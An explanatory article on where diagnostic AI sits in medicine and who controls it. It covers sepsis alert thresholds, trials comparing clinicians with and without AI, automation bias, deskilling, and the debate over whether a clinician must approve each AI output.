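# Who should control diagnostic AI in medicine: clinicians, patients or health systems

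## Where can diagnostic AI sit, and who controls it in each place?

Diagnostic AI is software that suggests what condition a person has, how urgent it is, or how likely the person is to deteriorate. Researchers built the earliest examples for doctors in the 1970s. Today people also ask chatbots about their symptoms, and hospitals run prediction models on all their inpatients. Whoever controls the software decides who sees its output, who can overrule it, and how many false alarms to accept for each early warning.

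Ruth, an invented patient, is 66 and lives alone. She has had a fever since yesterday and keeps losing track of what she was doing. In the evening she describes the fever to a chatbot on her phone and asks whether she needs a doctor tonight. The chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on very large amounts of text that answers in ordinary language. Only Ruth reads the answer. This is **patient-held AI**, meaning diagnostic AI that a member of the public consults directly.

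The next morning her daughter drives her to an emergency department. The doctor examines her and types the findings into a diagnostic program, which returns a list of possible causes, including sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. The doctor strikes out what does not fit and orders tests. Here the AI is a **clinician tool**. Its output goes to a doctor, nurse or clinical officer (a health worker without a medical degree who diagnoses and treats patients in many African countries), who decides what to do with it.

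The doctor admits Ruth to a ward where another program is already running. Every 15 minutes, it uses the latest entries in her electronic health record, the hospital's digital file of her test results, prescriptions and notes, to calculate a score for her risk of sepsis. If the score passes a set level, a nurse gets an alert. Neither Ruth nor her doctor asked for this. The program is an example of **health-system AI**, which is diagnostic AI that a hospital, clinic network or insurer runs over all its patients or records, whether or not a patient or clinician requests it.

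The table gives the usual arrangement in each place. Individual products depart from it.

| | Patient-held AI | Clinician tool | Health-system AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the query | The patient | The clinician | Nobody; the software runs on a schedule |
| What data the system sees | What the patient types, photographs or uploads, and readings from devices she wears | What the clinician enters, or the scan or test result in question | The record: age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments, drugs given, procedures |
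| Who sees the output | The patient, and anyone she shows | The clinician | The staff to whom the hospital sends alerts; seldom the patient |
| Who may act on it | The patient, by seeking care or waiting | The clinician | Ward staff |
| Who sets the alert threshold | The company that makes the product | Usually the maker, sometimes the hospital or practice | The hospital |
| Who can switch it off | The patient, by not using it; the company, by withdrawing it | The clinician can ignore it; the employer can remove it | The hospital; a nurse can dismiss an alert but cannot stop the scoring |

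The entries on health-system AI are based on the sepsis model that the American company Epic Systems supplies with its record software. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* lists the data that go into the model. The 15-minute interval comes from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which followed the model at four US health systems.

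The systems have access to quite different information. The chatbot has no blood results for Ruth and no sign of her confusion unless she mentions it, which a confused person may well not do. The ward model has her blood results but no record of what her daughter noticed at home. Some of this gap is closing, since technology companies have begun to sell health chatbots that users can connect to their medical records.

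Information flows poorly in the other direction because most consumer tools have no link to the health service. Ruth's doctor will learn what the chatbot told her only if she brings it up, and few patients do. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 30% of physicians thought that most of their patients were probably using AI, while 8% said that most of their patients told them so. Another 29% had never had a patient mention it.

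### What a threshold decides

Ruth asked the chatbot a question of triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. Rating her case as less urgent than it is would be under-triage, and rating it as more urgent would be over-triage. Any system that sorts people must trade one error against the other, and researchers describe this trade-off with a few standard measures. **Sensitivity** is the share of people with a condition whom a test flags. **Specificity** is the share of people without the condition whom the test does not flag. **Positive predictive value** (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the condition.

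In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 patients, 30 of whom are developing sepsis, and uses a model with 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The model flags 18 of the 30 and 97 of the other 970, so its PPV is 18 out of 115, or about 16%. The hospital then lowers the alert threshold, which raises sensitivity to 80% and cuts specificity to 80%. Now the model flags 24 of the 30 and 194 people without sepsis, and the PPV drops to 11%. Six more patients get an early warning, and the nurses answer 97 more false alarms. On a ward, the hospital decides whether that change is worthwhile. The answer depends on what else the nurses would have done with the time, which these statistics don't measure.

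PPV also depends on how common the condition is among the people tested, so a tool that is tolerable on a ward may be close to useless at home. If 10,000 feverish people used the first version of this imaginary test at home, and 10 of them had sepsis, it would flag 6 of those 10 along with 999 of the other 9,990, for a PPV of 0.6%.

In practice, thresholds vary from place to place. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled studies of Epic's original sepsis model that used cut-offs of 5, 6 and 8. The current version gives a score from 0 to 100. Wong and colleagues calculated that, to catch 60% of its sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would need a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia would need one of 37. If both had used those thresholds, a patient with a score of 20 would have triggered an alert at Michigan but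 not at Emory. A chatbot has no threshold that its user can see. How readily it tells people to go to hospital depends on choices its developer made in training, and may change with the next update.

Researchers do not always have real patients on whom to measure this, so many studies use vignettes, which are written case descriptions. Vignettes are cheap and repeatable, but they describe the illness more tidily than Ruth did.

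### Who "the hospital" is

The hospital sets the alert threshold and controls whether the model is on, but that leaves open who inside the hospital makes those decisions. At the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, each site tuned Epic's new model on its own past patients, then moved its alerts from the old model to the new one and left the old one running silently. Patients' care now depended on a different algorithm, and no individual clinician had to agree to the change.

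ONC, the US government's office for health information technology, asked hospitals in a 2024 survey who was accountable for evaluating predictive models. Sixty-six percent named a dedicated committee or task force, 60% named department heads and 55% named a senior executive. Most named several. Vendors also have some influence, since 80% of the hospitals with predictive AI used models from the company that supplied their record system. Physicians would like more say. In the American Medical Association's survey, 55% wanted a consulting role when their practice adopts AI, and another 30% wanted to be responsible for the decision.

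*AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* (Angus, Khera and colleagues, 2025) divides health AI differently, into clinical tools, direct-to-consumer tools, business operations tools and hybrids. It counts sepsis alerts as clinical tools, which makes sense given their purpose, but a classification by control would put them elsewhere because the ward doctor did not request the alert and cannot turn it off.

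Some products don't fit neatly into one category under either scheme. AI scribes, which turn the conversation between doctor and patient into notes and bills, may also suggest a diagnosis, so a hospital that bought them for paperwork can end up giving its doctors second opinions they didn't request. A smartwatch that warns of an irregular heartbeat is patient-held, but the warning comes without the wearer asking for it. Tools from different placements can also be used in the same consultation. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality expects that clinicians will work with sepsis models in the health record while their patients bring AI apps of their own.

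### Autonomy is a separate question

Where the software sits does not determine how much it may do on its own. The output of **autonomous AI** takes effect without a clinician approving it first. With a **human in the loop**, a person must approve each output before it takes effect, as Ruth's emergency doctor did. With a **human on the loop**, a person monitors the system and can step in, but does not approve each output.

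In all three placements, AI can work with or without a clinician checking each output. No clinician checks what Ruth reads on her phone, so patient-held AI is normally autonomous, with the patient as the only safeguard, but a clinic could offer a chatbot whose answers a nurse reads before they go out. Among clinician tools, *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right not to be subject to automated decision-making* describes an application that classifies a skin lesion as benign or malignant, while the doctor also examines the lesion and makes the diagnosis. IDx-DR diagnoses diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina from diabetes) without any clinician reading the images, and AHRQ describes it as fully autonomous. On Ruth's ward, a nurse must respond to the sepsis alert before anything happens. If the hospital connected the same score to the laboratory so that a high value automatically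 ordered a blood test, the AI's placement would stay the same, but the human would move from in the loop to on the loop.

American billing codes draw finer distinctions. Frank, Jarrin and colleagues (2022), in *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines*, set out the categories that the American Medical Association added to its code set that year. Assistive software detects something that a physician might miss and leaves the analysis to her. Augmentative software analyses or measures, for instance by estimating blood flow in the coronary arteries from a scan, and the physician interprets the result. Autonomous software reaches a clinical conclusion without a physician's involvement at the time, and it comes in three levels:

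- At level I it offers options, and a clinician must act to carry them out.
- At level II it starts the action and alerts a clinician, who has the chance to override it.
- At level III it starts the action, and a clinician who objects must take the initiative to stop it.

The billing codes therefore use "autonomous" more broadly than the definition above. Level I still has a human in the loop before any treatment begins, and level III has a human on the loop at most. Some level II systems also need a clinician to act before anything happens, while others don't. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of robots and AI in clinical care, recommends dropping the single label and reporting separately what the machine can do, what it can recommend, how far the work proceeds without human input, and who approves, overrides and remains accountable.

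It is disputed whether a clinician's approval improves the result. Critics cited in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* point out that a clinician may approve a wrong answer or overrule a right one. Approving a wrong answer can result from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when one's own judgement or the evidence contradicts it.

### How the placements arose, and how common they are

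Tools for clinicians came first. MYCIN, Iliad and Quick Medical Reference, programs of the 1970s and 1980s, stored medical knowledge as rules. They were an early form of clinical decision support, the regulatory name for software that informs a clinician's decision. The National Academy of Medicine's *Meeting the Moment* attributes their decline partly to cases that the rules did not fit and partly to the need for doctors to retype long lists of findings, because the programs were separate from the hospital's other systems. Symptom checkers later brought a similar question-and-answer format to the public on websites. Electronic records removed the retyping and allowed software to score every patient automatically. Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018 and a rebuilt one in 2022. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and LLMs have since spread well beyond the public's phones. By 2024, according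 to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*, 31.5% of US hospitals had generative AI, which includes LLMs and other systems that produce text or images, inside their record systems.

Good counts of use exist mainly for the United States. In January 2026, 17% of the 1,342 physicians who answered an American Medical Association survey said they used AI for assistive diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. That is roughly a quarter of the 72% who reported any use of AI. The figure is self-reported and may miss some diagnostic work, because 39% used AI to summarise research and standards of care, which a doctor may look up with a particular patient in mind.

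Patient-held AI reaches more people. KFF (2026), a health-policy research organisation, polled 1,343 US adults in February and March and found that 32% had used AI for information about their physical or mental health in the past year. It also found that 27% had used AI to look up symptoms or conditions, 16% had asked it whether to see a doctor, and 13% had uploaded personal medical information such as test results. In a further poll in May, KFF (2026) found that 29% used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024.

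Health-system AI is the hardest kind to measure by number of people, because most patients it scores do not know about it and so cannot report it in a survey. It is easier to count hospitals, and ONC found that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI within their record systems in 2024. About nine in ten of those used it to predict risks for inpatients. Among hospitals that belonged to a group, 86% used such models, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. Epic told Wong and colleagues that 731 hospitals were running the newer version of its sepsis model in August 2025, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the original. At the University of Michigan, the median patient in their study received 93 sepsis scores during one hospital visit.

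## Do clinicians diagnose better with AI than without it?

Doctors who use AI usually diagnose written cases somewhat better than doctors who don't. But on many of the same cases, the AI alone scored higher than the doctor and AI together. This weakens the most common argument for making diagnostic AI a tool for clinicians, which is that they will use its good advice and reject the rest.

### Trials on written cases

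The dispute began with a small trial at the end of 2023. Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians from internal, family and emergency medicine an hour each to work through up to six vignettes. Half, chosen at random, could use only their normal resources, such as web searches and reference works. The others could also use GPT-4, an LLM that OpenAI had released that year. The trial report, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), scored the physicians' reasoning as well as their final diagnoses. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a comment article in *Nature Medicine* that tabulates trials of this kind, reports that physicians scored 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, a difference small enough to be chance. GPT-4 by itself scored 92%.

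Goh's group then tested decisions about patient care, using 92 physicians and five vignettes that revealed details in stages. Physicians scored 35.7% without GPT-4 and 43.0% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%. Physicians with GPT-4 therefore did nearly as well as the model alone, although *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that they took longer than those without it. McDuff and colleagues (2025) tested a Google model on 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The right diagnosis was among the first ten suggestions in 44.4% of cases when internists worked without the AI, 51.7% when they worked with it, and 59.1% when the AI worked alone.

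Those models are several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of what AI can do now. The shortfall of doctors and AI working together is more interesting, because it depends on how doctors use advice, and doctors have changed much less than the models since 2023.

Better software can shrink the gap between doctors using AI and AI alone. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reused Goh's vignettes with a customised GPT-4. The doctor and the AI analysed each case separately. The program then showed the two analyses side by side, marked where they disagreed and criticised each diagnosis, and the doctor could ask it questions. Of the 70 doctors, 27 saw the AI's analysis before writing their own and 43 afterwards. Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources, 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second. The AI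 alone scored 87%, which was not reliably different from the doctors' scores with AI in either order.

The 75% came from answers the second-opinion group wrote before seeing the AI's analysis, so part of that group's improvement may come from looking at the case twice. Seeing the AI's analysis also made some answers worse. Scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of the second-opinion cases and fell in 8%.

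Two prominent studies of 2026 compared doctors with the AI alone, on material closer to practice. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, tested OpenAI's o1 in six experiments, one of which used the records of 76 real emergency patients at a Boston hospital. The model and two attending physicians each proposed diagnoses for when the patient arrived, first saw a physician, and was admitted. Other physicians graded the lists without knowing who had written them. The model's lead was largest at arrival, when the least information was available. It named the right diagnosis or something very close to it in 67.1% of cases at that point, against 50.0% and 55.3% for the physicians, according to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians.

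In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey pointed out that the model wrote second opinions from notes and made no decisions in real time. He objected to reading the result as the AI beating doctors at emergency medicine, as newspapers easily could. In another of the six experiments, on management decisions, the model scored 89% and physicians 34%. allenlimd's critical letter on the study, *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, argues that this 55-point gap cannot be clearly attributed to a better model.

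Ferber and colleagues (2026), in *Nature*, tested an AI system that chose which examinations and tests to request from the record. The system, which used GPT-4o and o1-preview, worked through 574 past cases in a simulated emergency department, and ten physicians did the same for 311 of them. The AI reached the right diagnosis in 87.8% and the physicians in 78.1%. The AI also requested more of the relevant procedures (53.5% against 38.3%). The cases covered only eight diagnoses, and the simulated patients' answers came from discharge summaries, which hospitals write after making a diagnosis.

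AI helps doctors most with rare diseases. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a model called RaDaR at Tsinghua University and randomised 84 physicians from 28 hospitals, 76 of whom finished. Each physician diagnosed five cases from their own specialty. Unaided, the two groups got 11.5% and 13.3% right. The control group got 28.0% right with internet search, while the other group got 49.4% right with internet search plus RaDaR, in about the same time per case. The gain is probably largest here because a neurologist who has never seen a disease that affects one person in a million may still recognise that it fits once its name is on a list.

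RaDaR also made the doctors more confident. Physicians using it reported high or very high confidence in 65.9% of the cases they got wrong, compared with 27.1% in the control group. Combined with the error rates, these figures suggest that confident misdiagnoses made up about 33% of all diagnoses in the RaDaR group and about 20% in the control group. The analysis was exploratory, but the result is worrying because doctors who are sure of a wrong diagnosis may be less likely to refer the patient to someone else.

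| Study | Measure | Clinician without AI | Clinician with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | Diagnostic reasoning score | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues, 2025 | Management score | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff and colleagues, 2025 | Right diagnosis in top ten | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Everett and colleagues | Diagnostic reasoning score | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) | 87% |
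| Brodeur and colleagues | Right or nearly right at emergency triage | 50.0% and 55.3% | Not tested | 67.1% |
| Ferber and colleagues, 2026 | Right diagnosis, simulated emergency department | 78.1% | Not tested | 87.8% |
| Chen and colleagues | Right rare disease | 28.0% | 49.4% | Not tested |

The percentages measure different things, so only comparisons within a row mean anything.

### What written cases leave out

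In a vignette, much of the diagnostic work has already been done. Ruth's doctor had to notice that Ruth was losing track of the conversation, ask her daughter whether this was new, and decide that it belonged in the notes. A vignette would just state that the patient has been confused since yesterday. "AI alone" therefore usually means an AI that reads what a clinician chose to ask, look for and write down. These scores do not show how well it would diagnose without a clinician.

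Google's researchers have tested an AI against doctors by having both interview actors who play patients. In Tu and colleagues (2025), the AI's first-choice diagnosis was right in 78% of 159 scenarios, compared with 66% for primary care physicians. However, everyone communicated by typing, which put the doctors, but not the AI, at a considerable disadvantage, because doctors rarely type to patients and could not do a physical examination.

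Editors of published cases choose ones that have an answer and include the clues needed to reach it, whereas real patient records contain copied text, irrelevant findings and gaps. Brodeur and colleagues warn that such tests may overstate how well a model would do with messy data. Vignettes also leave out patients who refuse a blood test or get better while the doctor waits. *AI Consilium* cites a pooled analysis by Wang and colleagues in which clinicians with an LLM did better on average than those without one on several diagnostic measures, but there was a substantial risk that weak study designs and unpublished negative results had inflated the result.

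### Why a good doctor can lower a good machine's score

Even a competent doctor can make the combined result worse, as some simple arithmetic shows. Suppose an AI is right in a share *a* of cases. The clinician overturns a share *o* of its right answers and corrects a share *c* of its wrong ones. The pair is then right in

*a*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

of cases. The AI alone is right in *a* of them, so the pair does better only if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *ao*. In words, the clinician must rescue more of the AI's wrong answers than she spoils of its right ones.

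If an AI diagnoses 900 of 1,000 patients correctly, a doctor who corrects 30% of its errors fixes 30 diagnoses. If she also overturns 5% of its correct diagnoses, she adds 45 errors, and their combined accuracy is 88.5%, below the AI's 90% alone. If she overturns only 2%, she adds 18 errors, and their combined accuracy is 91.2%. She improves on the AI only if she overturns fewer than 30 of its 900 correct diagnoses, or about 3.3%.

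The margin depends heavily on how accurate the AI is. If the AI is right for 60% of 1,000 patients, the same doctor would correct 120 of its 400 errors, and she could overturn up to a fifth of its right answers before doing net harm. If it is right for 98%, she would correct 6 of its 20 errors and could overturn no more than 0.6% of its right answers. As the AI improves, a supervisor must be more selective about overruling it to improve on its results. Results like those above have led some physicians to predict, in an August 2026 *JAMA* article summarised by epocrates, that AI alone may come to outperform a clinician working with AI at some tasks.

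The formula counts all errors equally, although patients would not. A doctor who changes 45 correct AI diagnoses of minor rashes to wrong ones, but corrects the AI on 30 melanomas, lowers the score even though she does more good than harm. The formula also leaves out what the doctor knows that the AI was not told. Written cases give her little chance to use such knowledge, so *c* could be higher in practice than these trials suggest.

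Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians working in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw the answer from an AI called CORA, along with the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own. Over 736 pairs of decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. It improved for 37 physicians, stayed the same for eight and fell for one.

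CORA's own answer was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, calculated from the study's counts. The physicians ended up wrong on 67 of those 644, so *o* was 10.4%. They ended up right on 31 of the 92 that CORA got wrong, so *c* was about 34%. They caught a respectable third of CORA's errors but still finished five percentage points below it, because they gained 31 right answers and lost 67.

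In 61 of those 67 cases, the physician started with a wrong answer, saw the right one from CORA and did not adopt it. In the other six, the physician abandoned a right answer that CORA shared. Reluctance to change one's mind therefore accounted for most of the right answers lost in this study, although worries about doctors using AI mostly concern blind obedience.

### When doctors trust the wrong answer

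In 17 of the 48 decisions where the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer. This automation bias depended strongly on the citations. Physicians switched to a wrong answer in 15 of 23 cases when they judged that at least one cited passage supported CORA's wrong answer, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no support. Citations worked in the same direction when CORA was right. Physicians who had started out wrong adopted its answer 76.9% of the time if a citation seemed to support it, and 34.0% if none did.

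The wrong answers were CORA's own mistakes rather than planted errors, and the invitation did not tell participants to expect any. This makes the setting fairly realistic, but the researchers did not control which wrong answers came with convincing citations, and those questions may simply have been harder. The rate of switching is also a rough estimate, since there were only 23 such decisions. Every physician answered twice and there was no comparison group, so some of the overall improvement may again come from a second look.

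In a trial described in *AI Consilium*, Jabbour and colleagues controlled the AI's errors by giving clinicians a model with a built-in systematic bias. The clinicians' accuracy on vignettes fell, and adding visual explanations of how the AI had reached its answer did not remove the effect. Umerenkov and colleagues found that written explanations from an LLM made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors of some importance. Chanda and colleagues cite similar work with heatmaps, coloured overlays that mark the part of a scan an AI relied on, which made radiologists quicker to defer to both right and wrong diagnoses.

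An explanation or a cited source may not be enough for a doctor to check an AI's answer, though designers and regulators tend to assume it is. A passage about the right disease and drug can look like proof yet lack the fact that would settle the question. Checking the passage takes time, and a busy doctor may assume that somebody has already checked it because it is cited.

Doctors' diagnoses can also influence the AI's. Everett and colleagues compared the doctors' first three diagnoses with the AI's supposedly independent list. In a sample of cases, the AI's list contained all three 3% of the time when the AI went first, and 48% of the time when the doctor went first and the AI could see her answer. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports related effects across eight models on cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Telling the AI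 what the doctor thought sometimes improved its advice and sometimes made it harmful. An AI that has read the doctor's diagnosis gives a poorer second opinion than it appears to, since it may just be repeating what the doctor said. In the arithmetic above, *a* then depends on the doctor as well as the AI.

### Advice with something missing

Missing advice is harder for a knowledgeable doctor to notice than a wrong diagnosis, and Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, suggest that it is also the more common danger. Their benchmark, which they have since revised and extended, contains 100 cases drawn from questions that primary care doctors at Stanford sent to specialists. For each case, physicians rated how much good or harm dozens of possible actions would do, such as ordering a test, starting a drug or sending the patient to an emergency department. An AI can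 fail by recommending something harmful or by leaving out something necessary.

In tests that ran to mid-2026, the 20 main LLMs and four clinical search tools gave advice that could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The clinical tools, which look up medical literature before they answer, had the lowest rates. Doing nothing could have led to severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system was safer than no advice. All the models did worse when the researchers changed details that should not have affected the recommendation.

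These figures describe what might happen if someone followed the advice as though it were complete, not how often patients were injured. The automatic grader often counted a step as missing if the AI implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. But the researchers called an error severe only when all three raters did, which would lower the rates.

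In the same study, 101 generalist physicians each wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked. Access to AI improved their plans, but they still scored below many of the AI systems alone. According to the transcripts, this was because those who consulted the AI sent it fewer than two messages per case on average and often left out its good recommendations. If they had added every recommendation from GPT-5.4 to their own plans, those plans would have scored higher than both their original plans and GPT-5.4's responses to their messages.

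This last result suggests a way around the arithmetic. A doctor who must choose a single diagnosis can accept the AI's answer only by giving up her own, but in a plan with many steps she can keep her own ideas and add the AI's. The doctor and the AI had missed different things, so the combined plan covers more. Some of the steps she adds will be unnecessary, and the benchmark doesn't account for cost, but combining the plans doesn't require her to be good at judging when the AI is wrong.

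### Real patients: breast screening and colonoscopy

The best evidence from actual patients comes from imaging, perhaps because image readers have a narrow task and can find out later what they missed. The largest trial, MASAI, took place in the Swedish breast screening programme. Topol (2026) writes in *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine* that it included more than 100,000 women, and that radiologists with AI detected about 30% more breast cancers, and 25% more invasive ones, than radiologists without it.

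Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. In the MASAI trial, software gave every examination in the AI group a risk score. Most examinations went to one radiologist, and those with the highest scores went to two, who also saw the spots the software had marked. This cut the number of readings by 44%.

Some cancers would never have caused symptoms, so finding more is not always beneficial. The trial therefore also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings because the earlier screening missed them or they grew quickly. The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the standard-reading group had 1.76, according to the final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026. This met the trial's aim of showing that AI-supported reading was no worse on this measure, but the lower rate with AI could be due to chance. Screening with AI caught 80.5%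 of cancers and standard reading caught 73.8%, and both correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer. It is not yet known whether AI-supported screening will reduce deaths.

MASAI is often, and rightly, cited as evidence for doctors working with AI, but its radiologists could not choose whether or how to consult the AI. The screening programme decided that the AI would read each image first and how many radiologists would read it. Part of the benefit may come from directing radiologists' attention to where it was most needed, which an individual clinician using AI cannot arrange.

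In colonoscopy, software watches the live video and marks possible polyps. According to Topol, it increased the detection of polyps and adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) by more than 20% across 40 randomised trials. As with the lists in NOHARM, the AI only adds candidates. Dismissing a false mark takes the doctor a few seconds, and she can still find what the software missed. Outside imaging, large trials with real patients are rarer, though one in Kenyan primary care found fewer diagnostic errors when clinicians had an AI to consult.

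The best-known warning about loss of skill also comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (of 795 patients) to 22.4% (of 648). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the study raises the possibility that a few months of AI help can make even experienced doctors worse at finding adenomas without it.

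The study does not prove that AI caused the drop, because it had no comparison group of centres that went without AI. Anything else that changed over those six months could have been the cause. Critics have pointed to workload as one possibility. The centres performed nearly 1,400 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with about 800 in the first, and hurried doctors find fewer polyps. Patients in the two periods may also have differed in ways that adjusting for age and sex did not capture. Three months is also too short to tell whether a loss of skill would deepen or whether doctors would recover after some practice without the software.

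If the effect is real, it matters most for the people who are supposed to supervise AI. A doctor who has stopped looking carefully will correct fewer of its errors, so *c* falls year by year even though her presence still reassures people. A hospital could check for this by occasionally having its doctors work without AI and tracking the results, which would also keep them in practice for when the system fails.

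### When the doctor and the AI disagree

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes three rules that philosophers and ethicists have proposed for a doctor who disagrees with an AI system. The first is to defer to the system, which Grote and Berens think is reasonable when she and the system are about equally confident, because it has probably learned from many experts. The second is to overrule the system, at least when she cannot verify its output. The third, proposed by Kempt and Nagel, is to consult another physician.

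The dermatology figures show how each of these options would have turned out. In 219 of the 736 decisions in Chanda's study, either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both. CORA was right in 171 of the 219, or 78%. Always deferring to CORA would have been more accurate than what the physicians actually did, but it would have replaced a correct first answer with a wrong one in the other 48 cases. Always overruling CORA would have left the physicians at their unaided accuracy of 70.8%. Calling a colleague at every disagreement would have meant a call in at least 219 cases, about three in ten, which few clinics could manage and few colleagues would accept.

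Pozzi and colleagues argue that no single rule fits every disagreement because disagreements differ in kind. Their example is a 75-year-old patient with a small clot in the lung, kidney disease and a history of intestinal bleeding. A hypothetical AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The doctor prefers to watch and wait, and the patient has had a bad experience with these drugs and fears another bleed. Guidelines do not settle which option is better. The doctor and the AI might agree on every fact and still weigh the risks of a clot and a haemorrhage differently, so past accuracy can't show who is right. The patient should have a large part in the decision because they have to live with the outcome.

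A doctor who disagrees with the AI about a fact should first check what information it had. It may have lacked a finding that she has, or it may have used a laboratory value that she overlooked. If something is missing, she should enter the finding but not her diagnosis, since including her opinion may shift the AI's answer towards it. If nothing is missing and she can't say why she disagrees, she should give a system with a good record on that type of case more weight than most of the dermatologists did. She should give weight to a citation only after she has read it and found the fact that supports the answer.

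Ruth's doctor can often settle a disagreement with the program by ordering a test. Suppose she thinks the fever is viral and the program ranks sepsis first. She may well be right, but she should order blood tests anyway, because they are cheap and untreated sepsis kills. She should also order them if she suspects sepsis and the program does not. Full-dose blood thinners are different because they can kill the patient, and there is no safe way to act on both opinions, so a disagreement about them is worth discussing with a colleague.

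## Must a clinician approve every output?

Doctors' associations and many regulators want a clinician to approve what diagnostic AI recommends before anyone acts on it. This rule protects patients only if clinicians catch more mistakes than they introduce, and the trials on written cases give some reason to doubt that they do. A few AI systems already perform narrow tasks without a clinician's approval. Nobody has yet shown in real patients that dropping this approval is safe for diagnosis in general.

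### The argument against approval

The boldest attack on the rule appeared in *JAMA* in August 2026. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Vinod Khosla and Neal Khosla argue in three steps:

1. LLMs already match or beat licensed physicians at five cognitive tasks: drawing out the relevant information from a patient, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease.
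2. Where AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it is also better than humans and AI together.
3. A clinician who reviews the AI's output to correct its errors is therefore likely to make care worse, and the harm will grow as AI improves and doctors lose skill by relying on it.

They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some real medical work, and perhaps a good deal of it, by 2030.

Emanuel, a former White House health adviser who teaches at the University of Pennsylvania, explained the second step in Southwick's interview *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026). He said that if an AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor who steps in is more likely to introduce an error than to find one. The arithmetic of overriding in the previous section supports him for an AI that accurate, but no AI in those trials came close to 99.9%.

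Two of the four have money at stake. Vinod Khosla is a venture capitalist who invested early in OpenAI. His son Neal runs Curai Health, an online primary care company, which he says he founded to prove that AI could outperform humans at the cognitive work of medicine. Both would probably gain if regulators stopped requiring a doctor's approval. Their main opponent, the American Medical Association, has an interest too, since it represents the doctors whose work AI would take over.

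The first step is that AI "rivals or outperforms" physicians, which includes ties, but the second applies only where AI is consistently superior. So the argument gives no reason to expect that a reviewer will do harm on tasks where AI and doctors are about equal.

### Are the five tasks the right measure?

Most of the evidence for the first step comes from simulated cases. Southwick reports that Eric Topol objected for this reason, saying that the superiority of AI over doctors "remains unproven". Emanuel agrees that there are too few studies in real clinics, and says the lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment is holding them back. He also says nobody knows precisely how often doctors misdiagnose patients, so there is no good error rate to compare an AI's with.

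Sumant Ranji, a physician, makes a deeper criticism in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. Researchers on the quality of health care distinguish processes (what clinicians do, such as gathering information, choosing tests and following guidelines) from outcomes (what happens to patients). Hospitals spent decades improving processes that were easy to measure, and found that patients did not always benefit. In Ranji's example, a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care, an LLM improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but did not change how often treatment failed.

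Clinicians were using the AI in the Kenyan trial, so the result is weak evidence of how AI would perform alone. Emanuel could even cite it in his favor, because the clinicians may have disregarded good advice. Still, an AI that orders more of the recommended tests will score better on most benchmarks whether or not those tests help anyone. Ranji wants comparisons in real clinics that measure outcomes, safety, patients' experience and unintended effects before AI replaces clinicians or teams of clinicians and AI. The approval rule needs the same kind of trial, because it became standard without one.

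### Does a reviewer always spoil a better machine?

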